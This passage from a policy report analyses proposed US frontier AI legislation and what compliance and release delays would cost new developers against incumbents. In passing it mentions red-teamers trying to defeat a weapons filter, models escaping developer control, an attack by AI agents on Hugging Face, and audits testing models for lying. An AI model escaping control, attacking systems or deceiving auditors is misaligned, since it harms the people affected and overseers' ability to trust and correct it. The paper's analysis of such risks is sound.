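The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It combines a transparency rule, an audit rule and a blocking power. It would not require approval for a model, and it would license only the private organisations that check the largest developers.

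Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would count as "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An official at the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

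In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill is aimed at "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not at startups. Most startups would fall outside it, but one trying to build a frontier model might not. The hypothetical entrant spends about $560 million a year, or $1.68 billion over three years. If 60% of that, just over $1 billion, went on development, the company would be a large developer. It would have to write a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly compliance audit, register and pay a fee, and provide regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. California would also ask it for a report with seven items.

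The FRONTIER Act's penalties would also cover smaller developers than SB 53's do. Any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The maximum fine for one day of one violation is 0.5% of the entrant's yearly revenue.

**Verification.** Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's framework is good enough, based on whether its precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months. The company could release a model without waiting for a report, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

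A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to be strict with a paying client.

**The biological trigger.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act's thresholds for casualties and damage match SB 53's, but SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, whereas the Act covers assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that gave a beginner unpublished but fairly elementary help could therefore meet the federal test but not California's.

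The "imminent" requirement is weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the harm to be close. Read literally, this covers any model that now carries a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to an attack, even if the attack is years away. A court might well read the word more strictly, but a careful drafter would specify whether the risk or the harm must be near.

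**How a block would work.** The power covers every frontier developer, including the smallest, and extends to training and internal use as well as release. It works in stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
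2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew a final order for further periods of up to 90 days, with a new finding each time.

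The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, which takes place inside the Secretary's own department. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", a phrase that federal contracting rules use for information that supports a reasonable belief. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. After that the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the burden would shift to the company to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

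If the Secretary fails to act, the company mostly benefits. When a company asks for a hearing and the Secretary doesn't decide, the Secretary can't issue a final order, and the provisional order expires on day 45. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. However, a company may apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the bill gives the Secretary 14 days to answer but sets no consequence for missing that deadline.

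One provisional order and one unrenewed final order could keep an entrant's model off the market for up to 135 days, three quarters of the model's 180-day sales period. An order can also restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. For a biological danger, the Secretary might require the company to withhold detailed laboratory help from unverified users while the rest of the product stays on sale.

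The order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models whose training relied substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. The bill leaves unclear what would happen to an unrelated startup that had already built its product on the model's open weights.

**Other federal and state action.** Under the July bill, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's preemption clause, which would override state law, targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden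 state rules on AI development for only three years. The July bill's preemption clause has no expiry date.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block AI models it judged unsafe. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies could challenge a decision in federal court. They would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz has described the talks as covering biological and nuclear threats. The bill would apply only to the most capable models. Among American companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are said to have such models.

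The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, leaving open two questions that matter for entrants. The first is who would run the safety tests, since Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The second is how the duty of care would apply before any harm occurs. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This would shift the burden of proof from the government, which must show carelessness under an ordinary duty of care, to the developer whenever the Secretary asked. If the Secretary could ask just before a release and block the model until satisfied with the answer, the rule would work much like pre-approval for the companies asked.

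Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model much harder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model.

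The most important difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act is whether a model stays on sale during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act keeps it off the market, while Anthropic's draft would normally leave it on sale until a judge ruled. Anthropic's draft is therefore better for an entrant with one product, but worse for everyone else if the government turns out to be right. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, which narrows this difference, but the department would still have to assemble evidence that satisfied a judge while people were using the model.

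Safety advocates objected to the draft. Stanciuc reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the draft's treatment of evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. He expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic admitted that the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

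Others want the government to set the standards that developers must meet. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, but not for a licence. Government standards can be combined with any of the four designs, and they could help an entrant by making clear in advance what it has to achieve.

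Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft the same day that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Like a duty of care, the House draft would strengthen enforcement after harm occurs, and it would not give any official authority over model releases.

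### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale, in a note to clients (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), describes the November results as a "blue tidal wave" and expects more congressional oversight of AI companies.

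| Proposal | Design | Biological trigger | Who must persuade whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Duty of care with audits | Weapon causing mass casualties | State persuades a court, usually after harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Access for testers | None; coverage depends on computing power | Nobody; the developer must take part | Not enacted |
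| FRONTIER Act | Blocking power with audits | Help that is not publicly available, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Secretary at the department's own hearing, then the company in court | Sent to House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty of care and blocking power | Biological threats, wording unpublished | Company may challenge a block in court | Talks stalled in September |
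| Anthropic's draft | Blocking power through a court | Imminent bioweapon risk, same casualty and damage figures | Commerce Department persuades a court first | Company revising part of it |

### Whether drug-style approval fits frontier AI

None of the federal texts that include a power to block models requires approval for each model. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, helps explain why drafters might hesitate to require it. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. The paper defines "approval regulation" as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes permission to sell depend on them. It concludes that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly.

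One problem is defining the product. Drug approval covers a particular substance, dose and use, but a developer can change a frontier model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools or loosening its safeguards, and any of these may alter the biological risk. If approval covers only the trained weights, a company could make an approved model more dangerous without changing them. If it covers the whole service, every update might need a new review, which would be hardest on a company with one product and a small compliance staff. The FRONTIER Act faces a similar problem in determining which changes call for a new transparency report. It defines a "substantial modification" loosely and directs the Commerce Department to write precise criteria within 180 days.

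Another problem is deep uncertainty, where people can't put reliable probabilities on the possible harms. Drug trials work because the patients in a trial resemble later patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a given reaction, a standard calculation puts the true rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. No similar calculation works for biological misuse, because 3,000 harmless conversations give little assurance about a person looking for the one prompt that defeats the safeguards. A biological evaluation can measure how much a model helps, but not how many people want that help.

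Carpenter and Ezell also point out that harms from AI may spread. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who can weigh them against the benefits and consent, whereas the victims of an epidemic haven't consented to the risk and may live in other countries. This weakens the comparison with drugs, because approval in one country doesn't protect against a model released in another. It also strengthens the argument for checking a model before release, since warning labels and informed users can't protect third parties.

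Finally, responsibility may be split between one company that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that sells it to the public, so an approval given to the first covers only part of what determines the risk. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval rules later, because they expect experience with other kinds of AI regulation, and better testing methods, to solve some of these problems. That is a reason to start with rules that produce evidence.

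### The safety case for approval

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that nobody can recall a biological capability afterward. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will reach every copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, but nobody can take back a protocol that a user has already saved or a pathogen made with it. A government that can block a model only after a week of sales may therefore act too late. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, for which even a few hours' delay can be too long.

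An approval rule also makes the company, which has the information about its product, produce the evidence. This is a large part of why drug makers run expensive trials. An official with the power to block a product has to notice a danger in something that somebody else built. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very large developers would have verifiers with a duty to raise the alarm, so a smaller company's model might be on sale for months before the Secretary had any reason to look at it.

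Suppose a given release would lead to a catastrophe with probability q if no authority intervened, and that the catastrophe would cost H. If an approval process would prevent it with probability a, and a blocking power with probability b, the extra protection from approval over a blocking power is worth q × (a − b) × H per release. Approval is worthwhile if this exceeds the cost of the added delay and paperwork, including any loss of competition.

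Suppose that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and that requiring approval would prevent it 80% of the time and a blocking power 50% of the time. If one release in 1,000 would otherwise cause such an epidemic, requiring approval is worth $300 million more per release than a blocking power, which exceeds the hypothetical entrant's annual earnings. If the figure is one in 100,000, the difference is $3 million, and a few days of delay to a popular model could cost more. The better choice therefore depends on q, the probability that a release would otherwise cause such an epidemic, which is deeply uncertain.

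Another reason for caution when q is unknown is that a government can approve a safe model later but can't undo the release of a dangerous one. But waiting only helps if the reviewers learn something in the meantime. If an application just sits in a queue for 60 days, the company is delayed and the public is no better informed.

Foreign competition can also weaken the case for requiring approval. If an attacker can download an equally capable foreign model, an American approval process prevents fewer attacks, so a falls towards b while domestic companies' costs stay the same. The case is therefore strongest for the first model to reach a new biological capability, because it has no substitute. That model is more likely to come from an incumbent than an entrant.

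## Estimating the fixed cost of compliance

Fixed cost is the easiest burden on an entrant to estimate, because anyone can list the tasks a rule requires and price each one. Few of the prices are public, though. In August 2025, when SB 53 still included audits, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what the bill would cost the state, mainly about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department of Justice, but not what it would cost developers. Anyone judging such a bill therefore has to build an estimate from government contracts for similar work, fees in other industries and guesses about hours.

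### Documents, incident reports and audits

The closest thing to an official estimate of paperwork time comes from a reporting rule that the U.S. Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for developers of very large models. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That is about 333 hours per company if the rule covered all 15, or 1,000 if it covered only five. Trade groups said the total was far too low.

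For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart also asked several chatbots to estimate the work that an early text of New York's RAISE Act would create. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and that text included testing and audit duties that New York later dropped, but the figures are useful as a rough ceiling on the paperwork. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the hypothetical entrant's revenue.

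No one has published cost estimates for SB 53's seven-item report or for incident procedures. The report should take hours or days to prepare. For incidents, a company needs someone who can recognise a reportable one and file within New York's 72-hour deadline, including at weekends, so the cost depends mostly on whether it already has a security team on call. Two dedicated employees at $250,000 each would cost $500,000 a year.

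A yearly audit of a frontier developer's safety framework has no published price either. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list what a company would pay for: the reviewer's fees, managers' time to negotiate the terms, employees' time in interviews, and lawyers to supervise what the reviewer sees. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so the paper warns that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies.

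Two small reviews give a sense of scale. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. At an assumed $3,000 a day each, that comes to $54,000. The cost was low partly because the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of the risk-assessment methods used by its own AI Security Institute (AISI).

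A yearly audit under Illinois's law would cover much more, and few firms can do the work. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed California's proposed audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but Illinois's audits begin in 2028. A shortage of auditors would raise prices for all clients, and small clients have the least bargaining power. A plausible guess is $500,000 a year, but the true cost could be several times higher.

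The auditor's access to the model also affects the price of an audit. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and more computing could sometimes make up for less access to a model's internal workings. They tested for unfairness, manipulated evidence and lying, so the result may not hold for biological misuse. If it does, a small company could offer an auditor deeper access instead of paying for more testing.

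### An application fee for approval

No American bill sets a fee for approving a frontier model, so the closest comparison is drug approval. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application that included clinical data. That is 2.3% of the entrant's revenue and 0.023% of the incumbent's. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, can have the fee waived on its first application.

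The waiver works well for a company whose first drug may sell for a decade. The hypothetical entrant's model sells for about 180 days, so the entrant would use up its waiver in half a year and then owe up to two full fees a year, or 4.7% of revenue. For a frontier model, a discount that continues while the company is small would work better. The FDA offers such a discount for medical devices, charging companies with sales of up to $100 million a quarter of the standard fee for premarket approval. The entrant would be too big to qualify, so a discount for frontier models would need a higher sales limit.

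### Why biological evaluations cost the most

Biological evaluations need scarce specialists, and developers have to rebuild them as models improve, because a question set that every new model answers perfectly no longer measures anything. Companies can't share the cost by publishing their questions, because the questions need to stay secret and later models might learn the published answers in training. There are three main kinds of test, and a developer that takes biological misuse seriously would probably use at least two.

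**Question sets** ask a model about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts. They are costly to write but cheap to run. Deloitte won a £400,000 British government contract to build a suite of automated tests of chemical and biological abilities (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A later contract paid it £950,000 for questions, grading guides, expert grading, and human expert scores to compare models against (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office put €9.08 million into a six-part tender (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth €1.8 million, according to a forum post (*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*). FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group that won that part and will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier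 models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*).

These governments are paying for tools to test many companies' models, so the prices are probably higher than what one developer would need to spend. But a developer starting from nothing has to do much of the same work and can't spread the cost over other companies.

**Expert red-teaming** means paying specialists to try to get dangerous help out of a model. It finds weaknesses that a fixed list of questions misses, but the result depends heavily on who takes part. No price for a biological exercise is public, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat a filter meant to block help with weapons. At $200 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $600,000. Anthropic paid far less because it offered a prize instead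 of wages, which works better for a famous company than for an unknown one.

**Controlled laboratory trials** directly measure whether a model helps people do the work. The cheapest published example is a short Imperial College study, which DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) lists at £210,281. The study was meant to compare people using a language model with people using internet search or a human expert.

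In the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading language models. Participants worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless one. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous material. Four people with language models completed the core tasks, against five without.

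Hong and colleagues do not give the cost of their laboratory trial. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in all. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to $566,000, excluding the laboratory, materials, sequencing and staff. A total of $1.8 million seems reasonable. AISI planned about 20 online or office studies of how much AI helps people, each with some 200 participants for four hours, or 800 hours per study. The laboratory trial used about 28 times as many participant hours as one of these studies.

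Even this trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% and 40%, but both groups finished near 6%, and their pooled estimate of the models' effect on a typical task ranges from a 26% reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, reliably detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, according to a standard sample-size formula. A trial of that size would have more than four times as many participants and, at the same cost per person, would cost about $7.5 million, or 3.8% of the entrant's revenue.

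Requiring such a trial before each release would therefore be very hard on entrants, and the trial would be a poor test of any particular model. The participants used models from mid-2025, which were out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Trials are better suited to checking whether cheaper tests predict how much a model helps people in practice, and one good public trial could do this for every developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, helped fund this trial, so incumbents already share some of the cost. Entrants can at least read the results for free.

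### Filters that grow with use

Many developers run misuse filters, which are smaller programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. None of the three state laws requires them, but a company may promise them in its own framework, and a pre-approval authority would probably expect them. Their running cost grows with sales, so it is a similar share of revenue for small and large companies.

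The cost of filtering has fallen quickly. The filter that Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that added about 1% and wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. If answering users takes half of a company's revenue, the older filter would cost the entrant $23.7 million a year, about 12% of its revenue. The newer one would cost the entrant $1 million and the incumbent $100 million, or 0.5% of revenue for each.

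Building a filter is still a fixed cost, because the developer has to decide what to block, produce examples, and test the filter against determined attackers. An entrant that can't reproduce the efficient version would be at a disadvantage, although Anthropic has published the general method and a company can buy or adapt an existing filter.

### What a $5 million bill means

These figures give a rough yearly budget for complying with a demanding rule that requires every kind of biological evaluation and an outside audit. The budget is based on one new model a year and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound for the British contract.

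| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its yearly review | 1,500 hours at $200 | $0.3 million |
| Reports and filings | 500 hours at $200 | $0.1 million |
| Incident procedures | Two employees | $0.5 million |
| Question sets and expert grading | British contract for £950,000 | $1.2 million |
| Expert red-teaming | 3,000 hours at $200 | $0.6 million |
| Laboratory trial with 153 people | Estimate from participants' hours | $1.8 million |
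| Outside audit | Guess; no published price | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $5.0 million |

Biological evaluations make up $3.6 million of the total, or 72%. Dropping the laboratory trial would reduce the bill to $3.2 million.

A cost of $5 million is 2.5% of the entrant's revenue and 0.025% of the incumbent's. The gap narrows because some costs rise with the number of models. If the incumbent released five new models a year and repeated the report, the red-teaming and the trial for each, it would pay $15 million, or 0.075% of its revenue. The entrant's cost as a share of revenue would then be 33 times the incumbent's instead of 100 times.

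A company that loses $30 million a month judges a cost mainly by how much sooner it will run out of money. An extra $5 million a year would shorten the entrant's 12 months of cash by about five days, which would rarely decide whether the company survives.

SB 53 itself requires far less of the entrant. On these assumptions, the report and incident procedures would cost about $600,000, or 0.3% of revenue, and the company would avoid most of that cost if it already had people on call.

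The cost also looks small beside that of training. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The full $5 million bill is 3.6% of this, and a smaller share once experiments, failed runs and researchers' salaries are included. If the entrant spends 60% of its $560 million yearly outlay on development, the bill is 1.5% of that spending.

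The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a still lower estimate. It priced the duties in a draft of the European law at about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. Evaluations made up three quarters of that cost, close to their share in the budget above. The percentage is so low partly because the total investment of almost €2 billion includes buying the chips outright. The same compliance cost is a little over 1% of the $140 million cost of renting them. The analysis also assumed that companies already had a red-teaming programme and would pay only for additions to it. It supported stricter rules, and the law that Europe adopted differs from the draft, so it is more useful as a guide to method than to current costs.

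The Future Society expected investment to rise 33-fold between models trained with 10^24 and 10^26 operations, but compliance costs to rise only 1.7-fold. On those figures, a low computing threshold such as the EU's burdens small developers far more than a high one does.

AI may lower some of these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. That would reduce the cost of paperwork and some testing, but it would save much less on trials in which people have to grow cells in a laboratory.

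### What companies already pay for

A rule costs a company only what it would not otherwise have spent. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the much smaller Cohere and Magic, so a well-funded startup can afford to write such a policy.

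Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published a safety policy and long system cards, so most of the items in the budget are not new costs for Anthropic. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million in total, and that the incumbent already does 90% of the work and the entrant only 20%. The rule then adds $500,000 to the incumbent's costs and $4 million to the entrant's. If the incumbent has 100 times the entrant's revenue, the added cost as a share of revenue is 800 times as large for the entrant, compared with 100 times if neither company had started.

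The same letter gives a good reason not to treat this spending as permanent. Anthropic warned that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If so, the rule costs an incumbent whatever it would have saved by cutting back. Nobody can observe that cost, but it would make the burden on incumbents and entrants less unequal.

Audits are an added cost for more of the incumbents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared companies' commitments. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had committed to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic had committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards work. OpenAI had committed to outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not to an audit of its compliance with its whole framework. Illinois's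 audit duty therefore adds little to Anthropic's costs and more to OpenAI's.

### What accounting and privacy rules did to small firms

The best evidence that disclosure rules burden small firms comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check them. It first applied to companies with at least $75 million in publicly traded shares.

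Peter Iliev used that cutoff in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). He compared otherwise similar small companies on either side of it, so that he could attribute differences between them to the rule. Audit fees rose by 98% for the companies that had to comply. Their reported earnings became more cautious, which may have been good for investors, but on balance compliance lowered the market value of small firms.

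Companies also tried to stay under the threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that exempt firms near it invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimated the cost of the rules from the bunching of firms below several such thresholds. It put the total for a median listed company at 4.1% of its market value, but concluded that regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

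The increase in audit fees is a relevant comparison for a safety audit that every developer must buy, but not for the hypothetical entrant under the state laws, because those laws exempt it from the audit from the start. By contrast, Congress did not permanently exempt companies below $75 million from the auditor's check until 2010.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gave small firms much less relief. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

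Those numbers are alarming, but most apps are tiny. A hobbyist whose app earns a few hundred euros a year will withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer, while a company that has spent $140 million on training won't abandon its model to save $5 million. The fall in new apps is a better warning, since a firm that never starts doesn't appear in a list of frontier developers. Even so, the cost of computing deters far more potential entrants than a compliance bill of this size could.

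*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), another study of the GDPR, is more worrying for AI. It tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, largely because of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

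Here small suppliers lost business because their customers cut back and kept the suppliers they knew. An exemption would not prevent this. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier may prefer one with a published framework and a clean audit, and the exempt entrant has neither. It may end up paying for both voluntarily, at the same fixed price as a much larger company. This could happen without any law, since large customers already ask for evidence of security, but a law that makes audits standard for the leading companies would reinforce the practice.

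### The jump at $500 million

An exemption based on revenue delays the fixed cost of compliance until a company outgrows the exemption. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, so the main duties of all three begin to apply to a growing company in the same January. One framework can serve all three states, but the company also needs an auditor, two sets of disclosure filings and a share of two regulators' costs. If all this cost $5 million a year, it would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just passed the threshold.

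Whether a company would hold back its growth to avoid the jump in compliance costs depends on its profit margin and how fast it is growing. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million of revenue beyond the $500 million threshold to cover $5 million of new costs. A company that doubles its revenue every year would earn that in about 26 days, so it has little reason to hold back. At 5% annual growth, it would take a full year, and the company might well consider staying below the threshold.

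The Sarbanes-Oxley threshold was also easier to avoid. A listed company could reduce the value of its publicly traded shares by paying cash to its shareholders, whereas an AI developer has to give up or delay sales to reduce its revenue. Because the AI laws are based on revenue in the previous calendar year, moving a large contract from December to January might put off the duties for 12 months. Lawmakers could remove most of the incentive to do this by averaging revenue over two or three years.

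Business groups objected to SB 53's revenue threshold on other grounds, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Governor Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because these "may inadvertently ignore key players". Without the revenue threshold, though, an entrant could face every fixed cost in the budget.

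A threshold can include both a revenue test and a spending test. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed covering companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which SB 53 treats as small. The revenue test would also have covered the hypothetical entrant, whose framework would have cost about $300,000 a year, or 0.15% of its revenue. That cost would have grown quickly if the same threshold had later triggered audits or biological evaluations.

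## Estimating the cost of delay before release

Spending $5 million on compliance would shorten the hypothetical entrant's 12 months of cash by about five days. A 45-day wait for permission to release a model would use up at least 45 days of it. Delay can therefore burden a new company far more than paperwork does, although much depends on whether the company can do useful work during the wait and knows in advance how long it will last.

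### Why a wait weighs more on a company with one product

A developer that has to wait loses the sales its new model would have made, while still paying researchers and renting chips. An incumbent loses only the extra revenue from the new model, and can pay its staff with revenue from its existing models. A startup waiting to release its first model has no revenue, so it pays for everything with its investors' money.

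*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern 2014), a Harvard dissertation on how the FDA approves medical devices, gives a simple model of how delay affects a firm's decision to enter a market first. A firm will do so only if the profit it expects exceeds the cost of going first, c(D, K), where D is the expected delay and K is the firm's capital. The cost rises with D. It falls with K because a poorly funded firm has less to spend on research and borrows on worse terms. A poorer firm will therefore enter fewer new markets than a richer firm that faces the same delay.

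A model's sales also end when rivals release something better, so a developer can't make up for a delayed release by selling the model for longer. Drug makers in Europe face a similar problem because their patents run from the date of filing, but a special certificate can restore part of the time that approval takes. Medical devices have no equivalent, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review. It describes an economic model in which a three-year certificate for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. A government could not easily offer AI developers similar protection, because it would have to stop their rivals from releasing better models.

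### The cost of 14, 45 and 180 days

Suppose a review takes 45 days, the period of government access in the Democratic bill, and starts when the model is otherwise ready for sale. The entrant's model stays on the market for about 180 days, so the wait uses up a quarter of that time. The company loses $30 million a month, so it loses $45 million during the wait, an eighth of its cash.

That figure applies if the entrant's previous model keeps selling at the usual rate. If the entrant has nothing on sale, it also loses about $25 million in revenue, and the delay uses $70 million, or 19% of its cash.

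Suppose the new model would add 10% to the incumbent's yearly revenue of $20 billion. A 45-day wait then costs the incumbent $2 billion × 45/365, or about $247 million. This is more than five times what the entrant spends, but only 1.2% of the incumbent's yearly revenue. The wait would not endanger the company, because its older models still bring in $20 billion a year.

| Length of review | Share of model's selling life | Entrant's cash used, older model still selling | Entrant's cash used, nothing on sale | Incumbent's lost revenue |
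|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | $14 million (4%) | $22 million (6%) | $77 million |
| 45 days | 25% | $45 million (12.5%) | $70 million (19%) | $247 million |
| 180 days | 100% | $180 million (50%) | $279 million (77%) | $986 million |

Either company could withstand a 14-day delay. With a 180-day delay, the entrant's model would be out of date by the time it was approved, and the entrant would have spent at least half its cash while waiting.

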